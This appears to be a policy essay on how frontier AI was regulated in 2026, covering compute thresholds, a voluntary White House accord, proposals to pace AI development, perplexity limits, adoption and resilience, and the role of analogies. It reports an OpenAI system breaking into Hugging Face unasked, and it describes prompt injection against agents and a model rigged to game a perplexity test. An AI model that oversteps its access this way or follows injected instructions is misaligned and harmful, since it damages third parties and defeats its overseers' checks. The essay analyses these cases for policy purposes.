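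Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that 10²⁵ is much closer to the frontier than Sacks thought. It also helps Anthropic's side of the argument, and outsiders can't check it. But Sacks and Kaplan may both be partly right, because lawmakers want the threshold to identify both the biggest developers and dangerous models. A threshold for the biggest developers should rise as they spend more on computing, while one for dangerous models should fall as training gets more efficient, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

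The revenue limit in the state laws protects small start-ups fairly well, since they stay exempt from the main duties whatever they train. The EU is better prepared to adjust which models its rules cover. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

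Lawmakers could instead use *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. But Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while scoring 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Testing finished models is a better guide to danger, but it can't tell a developer before training whether the law will apply. Compute may still help officials decide which models to look at first, as long as they can also look at others.

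### The White House Accord

The federal government's latest scheme has no threshold, because it applies to companies that agreed to it. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to:

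1. set up internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and behaviour and keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. have their own staff review whether the controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor assess them too;
4. give a committee of the board the job of reading both sets of findings.

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to watch over it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. The accord's text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Earlier the same day, however, Trump had promised never to stifle a technology he expected to be "bigger than the industrial revolution".

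In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he doubted the wisdom of putting so much faith in it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants regulation and strong legal liability instead.

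The accord most resembles the nuclear industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Unlike the accord, that institute had the backing of a regulator that could shut down a plant. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish companies that break public promises, which might give the accord some force. Duball points out that Trump omitted the commission from his list of agencies that would deal with problems.

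Congress hasn't set up federal oversight of frontier AI. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would do so, but in September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus on legislation "elusive".

| | Who is covered | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (repealed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Arms control, but with declarations only |
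| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵, or that the Commission designates | Product safety |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Product safety, with a published safety plan |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The same, with outside audits |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Industry self-regulation |

Unlike reactor licensing, none of these requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. The export control order against Anthropic in June 2026 came closer to licensing, under a law that Congress had written for other purposes.

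### Regulating models or their uses

Many people object that rules like these regulate a technology when they should regulate its uses. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made this argument against SB 1047 using the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate blenders and bombs than to hold the motor's maker responsible for both. Rules for models also burden people whose uses are harmless.

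This argument works well for most of the harm that AI does. If a bank's model turns down loan applicants because of their race, the bank chose to use it that way, and a regulator that knows about lending can deal with the bank. The argument is weaker for the dangers in SB 53. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and someone willing to commit it won't be deterred by a rule about using AI. The developer may be the only one who can intervene beforehand. A motor is also a minor and easily replaced part of a bomb, whereas a model might supply the knowledge that an attacker most lacks. Whether a particular model does so depends on the evidence, which is a reason to test models rather than assume that every large one is dangerous.

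Some failures have no user to regulate. In 2026 an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked it to. Duball describes a California class action in which the plaintiffs argue that the break-in violated a state computer crime law, and that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the AI acted autonomously. If the court agrees, existing laws that don't mention AI models may cover some of these accidents, though people can sue only after the damage is done.

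The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models and separate duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, its rules for the most capable models are in force, but most of its rules for high-risk uses are not.

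## Should policy slow AI, speed up its adoption, or strengthen defences?

Most AI laws let companies develop models as fast as they like, provided they manage the risks and report on them. During 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for limits on the pace of development, which would narrow the gap between what AI can do and how much the economy uses it. Other people want to narrow the gap by getting AI into more workplaces. A third policy aims to make hospitals, banks and power companies harder to harm, without changing the gap.

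### Slowing development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

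A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Sam Altman said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". His argument relies directly on the capability gap. A hospital that needs two years to adjust to each new ability can't catch up if another arrives every four months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a similar argument in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring frontier companies to have risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has itself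 adopted a 14-day wait.

Some invented figures show what such a wait would do. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after. The next five models then take 120 + 60 + 30 + 15 + 7.5 = 232.5 days. A wait before each one changes this as follows:

| Wait | Time for all five models | Time for the fifth alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 days | 7.5 days |
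| 14 days | 303 days | 21.5 days |
| 90 days | 683 days | 97.5 days |

The 14-day wait makes little difference to the first model, but it accounts for most of the time between the fourth and fifth. The 90-day wait keeps new models at least three months apart however good they get. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its previous model during the wait.

It is uncertain whether AI is speeding up its own development this much. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is a large effect, but well short of models that build their successors without people, which Amodei says don't exist yet.

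The main objection to a slowdown is that it would delay AI's benefits and might not bind every developer. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and slower AI could mean more cases like that. American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. If a 90-day wait delayed each American model by the full 90 days and Chinese developers kept their old pace, a nine-month lead would be gone after three models. Amodei therefore wants export controls and talks with China as well, and calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

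### A limit based on predicting text

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. For a yardstick they suggested *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

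perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The expression inside the brackets is the pretraining loss. Companies can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The faster fall makes OpenAI's proposal to limit AI's capabilities more urgent, but also means a badly placed limit could be out of date within months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be,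 who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His best example, given in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit between those losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Limiting loss could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

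A limit on loss could still slow progress considerably. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave similarly, a fixed limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Closed models may behave differently, since companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

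Companies could also cheat by making a capable model score badly on the perplexity test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and it complies with any limit on how low perplexity may go. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might work.

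Their other worry is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during a slowdown without using them. Somebody could steal the methods, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, because the delay is useful even if some fast progress follows. Slowing AI also doesn't always close the capability gap, since a company that trains a stronger model and delays its release widens it.

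### Who gains from a slowdown?

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the leading companies want rules to secure their position and keep out competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. He also doubts that the industry should police itself.

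It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies want rules that shut out competitors, since they would help write the rules and understand them better than anyone in government. But Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a wait that stops Anthropic from using its best model gives trailing companies time to catch up, which makes it a poor way to shut them out. Regulatory capture is more likely in the details, such as who decides whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

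*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked in September why companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, and two have already slowed down. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused some work in September at what it called "a real competitive cost". However, Anthropic's 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies can evidently slow down alone for weeks, but they probably wouldn't do so for much longer.

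### Speeding up adoption

The best historical argument for spreading AI quickly comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that countries gain lasting economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, more than by inventing it or dominating one new industry. He tests this on three industrial revolutions:

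- **Britain, from about 1780.** Historians often credit the cotton industry. Ding puts more weight on the spread of iron machinery, which depended on a large supply of mechanics with practical training. France had excellent scientists but fewer such people.
- **The United States, from about 1870.** Germany led in chemicals and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States pulled ahead by using machine tools in everything from guns to bicycles, helped by a broad system for training mechanical engineers.
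- **The United States again, in the late twentieth century.** Many people expected Japan to take the lead because it did so well in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that American firms put computers to use across more of the economy.

For AI, this suggests that a country should worry less about having the best model and more about whether ordinary firms have people who can put a model to good use. The case for spending on technical colleges is therefore stronger than the case for spending on chatbot subscriptions.

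Three cases are too few to prove Ding's argument, and each has other explanations, such as America's huge domestic market or Japan's banking crisis. The advantages also took decades to appear, so the argument is weaker if AI brings sweeping change within a few years. It is also weaker if AI can do the work of the engineers who would otherwise install it. Finally, the argument is about national power and doesn't address whether rapid adoption is safe.

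Governments have begun to act on similar ideas. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a "try-first" culture in American industry and for places where firms could test AI under lighter rules. OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 per agency. China's State Council announced its "AI Plus" programme in August 2025, with targets of more than 70% use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The European Commission followed in October with *Apply AI*, a strategy with about €1 billion for sectors such as health, energy and manufacturing.

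Results are hard to attribute to these programmes. China counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about double the number six months earlier, but that was before AI Plus began. According to Eurostat, the share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, mostly before Apply AI began. In the same survey, the share was about 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. Both countries are subject to the AI Act, so it can't explain much of the difference. Skills and the mix of industries are more likely explanations, which fits Ding's argument.

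The British government has produced some of the more useful evidence by trying AI on its own staff. In a trial across departments in late 2024, civil servants said that Microsoft's AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own trial and found no good evidence that the time saved made the department more productive. Models have improved enormously since then, but neither time saved nor wider use proves that productivity has risen. A government could easily meet a target for use, like China's, by putting AI in every new phone, whether or not anyone gets more done.

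George Osborne, formerly Britain's finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warns that a few countries will pull ahead unless others use AI more fully. OpenAI's education scheme offers teachers and students AI tools, training and certificates, and its first partners include Estonia, Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan. Osborne says that differences in use already bring real productivity gains, but the figures he gives measure use, not output. The education scheme includes large-scale research into how AI affects learning, which could eventually provide better evidence.

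The main objection to rapid adoption is that AI creates new weaknesses in the organisations that adopt it. If a company gives an AI agent access to its email and payments, an attacker can send a message with hidden instructions, and the agent may follow them as though they came from its owner. Developers haven't found a complete defence against this attack, which is called *prompt injection*.

### Strengthening defences

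In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour preparing for dangerous capabilities to spread (*resilience*) over trying to stop them from spreading (*non-proliferation*). They argue that non-proliferation has to work every time and gets harder as the cost of training a model with a given capability falls. It also concentrates AI in a few companies, so one failure or theft affects everybody.

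They think the best place to stop an attack is often far from the model. An email service, for example, can detect that a new account sent the same message to 50,000 people and block it, whether a model or a person wrote it. Many such defences are worth having even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these measures by when they act. Society can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it once it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, a law might deter someone from faking a video of a candidate before an election, labels on genuine footage might help voters recognise the fake, and officials might quickly correct the record.

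Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should prepare during the *adaptation buffer*, the period before cheap or open models match a frontier model's dangerous ability. Horowitz and Kahn take a similar view of export controls in their essay for AI Frontiers, arguing that the controls provide time and that the important question is how to use it.

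Some harms may be too large or too fast for even a resilient society to absorb. Society recovers from most frauds, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic. Resilience is also easy to recommend before anyone has to pay for it, but it is likely to be underfunded. A water company that spends more on security protects its neighbours as well as its customers and itself, so it will probably spend less than would be best for everyone.

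### Does slow uptake make society safer?

The best policy depends on the kind of harm. If the harm comes from AI's mistakes, slow adoption helps, because fewer hospitals, for example, will be using a faulty diagnostic tool. If people misuse AI, slow adoption may make matters worse, because attackers can use it before hospitals have adopted it for defence. If a model escapes its developer's control, slow adoption by hospitals makes little difference, because AI companies are the first to use their newest models.

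Misuse is the difficult case. Large organisations can be slow to defend themselves, even against attacks that don't use AI. In March 2017 Microsoft published a free patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to lock computers around the world, and it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts. The National Audit Office found that most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that the patch covered, but nobody had installed the patch. Hospitals can't always restart their computers to install an update, and old scanners may stop working after one. Power and water companies have similar trouble with control systems that run for decades.

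Attackers also face difficulties. Criminals who lock a hospital's files must still negotiate a ransom and launder the money. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that didn't work. But an attacker can fail at most of its targets and still do serious harm, since one serious flaw that a hospital misses may be enough to let it in.

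Defenders can sometimes move just as fast. A security researcher stopped WannaCry within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. During its recent training delay, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. But Anthropic already had the models and could move skilled staff onto the work. The open-source maintainers who struggled to patch the flaws found by Mythos Preview are probably more typical.

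The quickest defences don't require the organisation at risk to change much. A browser maker can send a fix to a billion computers overnight. Something similar is possible in biology, where companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that the screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on a patch, and a handful of suppliers made the change without their customers having to do anything. The patched software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

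Other biological defences remain slow however good AI gets. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so AI that designed it instantly would have saved less than a week. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the time between the design and regulators authorising the vaccine in December.

Slow uptake of AI offers some protection from its mistakes but little from people who misuse it, except where a supplier can defend everyone at once. This is a reason to speed up particular uses, such as finding flaws in hospital software, but not to hurry every firm into using AI for everything.

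### Which policies work together?

The period of greatest danger from a new ability runs from when attackers get it to when defenders are ready. Suppose a company trains a model with a new hacking skill, attackers can get a similar one after 180 days, and a hospital needs 540 days to protect itself. The hospital is exposed for 540 − 180 = 360 days. Various policies would change this:

| Policy | Attackers ready | Hospital ready | Days exposed |
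|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 180 | Day 540 | 360 |
| A 90-day delay, and the hospital waits too | Day 270 | Day 630 | 360 |
| A 90-day delay, and the hospital starts at once | Day 270 | Day 540 | 270 |
| No delay, but the hospital works twice as fast | Day 180 | Day 270 | 90 |
| A 90-day delay, and the hospital starts at once and works twice as fast | Day 270 | Day 270 | 0 |

The figures are invented, but the second row shows why a slowdown alone may achieve little. A slowdown helps only if defenders use the time, and they may need early access to the model to know what to prepare for. Anthropic's 14-day wait partly allows for this, because its staff can use a new model for safety and security work straight away. The company's recent pause in releasing new frontier models to the public is harder to combine with defence, because it keeps the models from most hospitals as well as most attackers.

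A government could slow AI development and speed up adoption at the same time. In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* called for fuller use of existing models. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on much more powerful ones. Firms would find adoption easier if models changed more slowly, because their staff training and checks would stay useful for longer.

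The conflict is mostly over money. AI companies need customers to pay for their data centres, and each new model helps attract them. A company that slows down while its competitors don't may lose the income it needs for safety work. Governments face a similar choice with public money. They could spend €1 billion helping thousands of firms try AI, or use it to replace hospital and water company computers that nobody can safely update. Judging by Ding's history, the first is the better choice over several decades, but the hospitals' problem is more urgent.

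## Do these comparisons change policy, or only justify it?

People who want to slow AI down tend to compare it to a bomb or a reactor, and people who want it to spread tend to compare it to electricity. They may have arrived at the policy through the comparison, or they may have wanted the policy first and looked for a comparison to justify it.

On the *persuasion* view, an official who hears AI compared to a nuclear reactor becomes more likely to support licensing. On the *justification* view, officials and companies choose policies for other reasons, such as money or rivalry with China, and then pick a comparison that supports those policies. Both views can be true of the same speech, because a speaker can pick a comparison out of self-interest and still change a listener's mind. The comparison changed policy only if a listener would have chosen differently without it.

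### Fifty-five comparisons

*AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons people have made for AI. They cover what AI is (a brain), how it works (autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool or an animal), what they use it for (a weapon) and its side effects (a pollutant). Nuclear weapons and electricity are both on the list. So is "frontier", a term that California has written into law. Many people no longer notice that it is a metaphor, but it suggests danger and opportunity in a place with few rules.

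Maas describes five stages at which a comparison can make a difference:

- Engineers and investors decide what to build. In the early 2000s, describing the electric car as a "computer on wheels" may have helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its own.
- Researchers decide what to study. Legal scholars who thought of software as similar to legal text paid more attention to its social effects.
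- Campaigners and officials decide which problems deserve attention. Stressing gruesome injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines, but worked less well against "killer robots".
- Officials decide which tools to use. If they think of AI as a product, they turn to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development.
- Legislators and judges decide how the law applies. Judges often extend an old rule to a new technology by asking what the technology most resembles.

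The effect of these comparisons is easiest to see in court. A US law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer may get some of that protection if judges treat the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but if they treat it as the author of its answers, the developer may be liable for the harm they cause. In copyright cases, artists have called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Their opponents compare the software to an inspector who measures every painting and keeps only the measurements.

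The artists and the companies choose comparisons that help them win, but a judge who accepts one may decide the case differently as a result. Outside the courts, Maas's examples are harder to interpret. The American military described the internet as another "domain" of war, like land or sea, and this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the military had good reasons to want a larger role in cybersecurity regardless of that description.

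### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments can separate the effect of a comparison from the speaker's motives, because researchers randomly assign who reads which comparison. In the best-known one, *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city and asked what the city should do. The reports gave the same statistics, but some called crime a wild beast preying on the city and others called it a virus infecting the city. Of those who read about a beast, 74% suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. In an online version where the two reports differed by only one word, the figures were 71% and 54%. Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

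Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the test in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They ran four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people, and the metaphor had no detectable effect in any of them. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they saw.

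Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had thought of neighbourhood watch schemes, one of the possible answers, as enforcement in 2011 but as social reform by 2014. The original effect reappeared when they counted that answer as reform, but when they counted it as enforcement, their new data and Steen's together pointed in the opposite direction.

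An effect isn't very solid if its direction depends on how one answer is coded. The next experiment avoided this problem by offering 521 people only two choices, police patrols or better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of people after "beast" and 53.4% after "virus". The 7.6-point difference is less than half the original 18 points, and about a third of the difference between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment.

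Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies of political metaphors, with 34,783 participants in total. They measured the effect as

d = (average view with the metaphor − average view without it) / standard deviation.

Overall, *d* was 0.11. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. For metaphors that appear only in the choice of words, *d* was 0.04 (about the 52nd percentile). For metaphors that organise a whole account, such as news coverage that treats an election as a game, *d* was 0.22 (about the 59th). Journal articles reported larger effects than theses and conference papers did, so the true figures may be lower.

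A senator who compares AI to a reactor and then talks about licences and inspectors is using the comparison to organise a whole account, so it may have more effect than a single word like "beast". But such an account usually contains different facts and arguments too, and much of the persuasion may come from those.

### Changing how people hear about AI

Experiments on AI also suggest that content matters more than wording. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read seven or eight pages about AI and answer questions before and after. Some read that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording made little or no difference to most answers.

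A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But no control group read the same articles without the nuclear comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the comparison mattered. The researchers also didn't ask about support for regulation.

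In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that a positive message about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidising its adoption. This shows that a short message can change views on AI policy, but the message didn't compare AI to another technology.

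The evidence on the "arms race" comparison is mixed. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an older survey experiment, tested several messages about competition with China. Most hardly changed people's preferences, but one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

Real events may persuade people more than comparisons do. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups that heard arguments about AI risk. Between rounds, the consultancy replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers that earlier groups had dismissed as scaremongering began to seem real to them. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but the change is large enough to take seriously.

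None of these studies tests the comparison that matters most for licensing, which is between AI and a nuclear reactor. To test it, researchers would need to give everyone the same facts about AI, compare AI to a reactor for only some of them, and ask them all whether a developer should need a licence.

Even a clear experimental result might be of little use in predicting what governments do, because officials don't simply follow public opinion. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. But in an April 2026 poll, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Yet federal policy in 2026 relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Officials also hear several comparisons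 at once, from people who want opposite things, whereas participants in an experiment usually read only one.

### Two patterns in American policy

Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, describes metaphors as something speakers choose strategically. If so, the same comparison should turn up on both sides of an argument, and policy should be able to change without it. The persuasion view suggests otherwise:

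| | If comparisons persuade | If they only justify |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a reactor | Most people who accept the comparison favour licensing | Both sides use it, and each picks the part of nuclear history that helps |
| AI as a nuclear technology | Chip controls loosen after officials give up the comparison | Chip controls can loosen while officials still use it |

The reactor comparison seems mostly to justify policies rather than change them. People who want licensing talk about meltdowns and inspectors, while people who oppose it can point to reactors that opened years late at twice the price. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the comparison was a great one, and in 2025 that requiring approval in advance would be disastrous. Reactors hadn't changed much in those two years, but senators now mostly wanted to hear about beating China.

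One side compares AI to a reactor accident, and the other compares it to the reactor industry. People's existing worries seem to decide which comparison they find convincing.

The justification view also has a weakness, because it can explain almost any position after the fact. A leading AI company might support licensing to keep out competitors or oppose it to move faster, so either position looks self-interested. The view is less convincing for someone like David Robinson, who recommended nuclear-style caution as he left OpenAI and had no obvious commercial reason to do so.

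Chip policy is a better test because the dates are known. The strongest evidence that officials were persuaded comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It reports that senior Biden officials became more worried about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) after ChatGPT's release. The idea spread in Washington that it would arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. Policy then settled on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. The first chip controls, however, date from October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT came out. Those ideas may explain why the government later tightened the controls, but they are a poor explanation of why it introduced them.

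The policy then reversed, but officials kept using the comparison. In 2025 President Trump's energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and the same administration let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China and later approved the much stronger H200. A government guided by the Manhattan Project would be unlikely to sell equipment to its main rival. Nvidia's sales, the government's share of the revenue and the hope of making Chinese developers dependent on American chips explain the decision better. Amodei's comparison of chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea didn't stop the H200 sales. The government tightened the rules again in November 2026, after a scandal over diverted chips.

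Comparisons may still have influenced the decision by persuading officials. The commerce secretary talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that comparison may have replaced another in officials' minds. But he would have to have believed it before he decided to allow the sales, and no public evidence shows whether he did.

The justification view better explains the direction of American policy, but two patterns from one country are weak evidence, especially when the outcomes were already known. Comparisons may matter more at other stages that Maas describes, such as when officials decide which problems deserve attention or judges decide how a law applies. In Bernstein's case, for example, the judges disagreed partly over whether source code was more like an equation or a tool.

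### What would settle it

Drafts and internal memos would be the most useful evidence. Officials may have got the idea of a licence from the comparison with reactors if they discussed reactors before anyone had proposed one, but probably didn't if reactors first appeared in the speech announcing the policy. Governments seldom publish such records quickly, and the Trump administration has kept secret even its finished framework for releasing models.

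Comparing countries would help too. A country with no large AI developers has different commercial interests from the United States, but its officials hear many of the same dual-use comparisons. If they still choose similar rules, that would be some evidence that the comparisons persuaded them, though they might just be copying a larger country.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI hasn't become a strongly polarising issue. A study of similar size could test how people in those countries respond when AI is compared to a nuclear reactor. Germany and Italy closed their reactors and the United States kept most of its reactors, so the comparison might well push people in different directions.

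Testing officials directly is harder because the likely effect is small. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. The US Congress has only 535 members, so even if all of them took part, the experiment could easily miss the effect. Researchers would also have to include congressional staff or state legislators.

### How to check a comparison

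Readers can judge one of these comparisons without knowing the speaker's motives. Maas suggests asking which features a comparison stresses, which it hides, and what other comparisons would imply. For a policy proposal, the three most useful questions are which feature the two things are supposed to share, whether the policy depends on that feature, and what policy a different comparison would support.

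| Claim | Which feature is supposed to match? | Does the policy depend on it? | What would another comparison recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips are like enrichment plants, so governments should control exports | Few suppliers can make them | Yes, and the controls weaken if other suppliers catch up | Machine tools: sell them, and compete by using them better |
| A frontier model is like a reactor, so it needs a licence | One failure could harm many people | Partly: the regulator also needs a way to judge the risk | Electric motors: regulate what people build with them |
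| AI is like electricity, so society has decades to adjust | Firms must reorganise before they benefit | Only for economic effects, since an attacker needn't reorganise anything | Computer viruses: prepare defences before the danger spreads |

Asking whether the policy depends on the matching feature reveals the most mistakes. For example, electricity is a good comparison for how slowly firms reorganise, but not for how quickly hackers could use AI, so it doesn't show that there is plenty of time to prepare for AI-assisted hacking.

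When two comparisons lead to opposite policies, it helps to find the factual disagreement behind them. People who compare chips to enrichment plants usually expect AI to give a country decisive power soon, while people who compare them to machine tools usually don't. Evidence about how fast AI is improving is relevant to that disagreement, but more nuclear history is not. On licensing, the disagreement is about whether the developer or the user can better prevent the harm. The answer differs between a biased loan decision and help with making a pathogen, so a government may reasonably use both comparisons for the same model.
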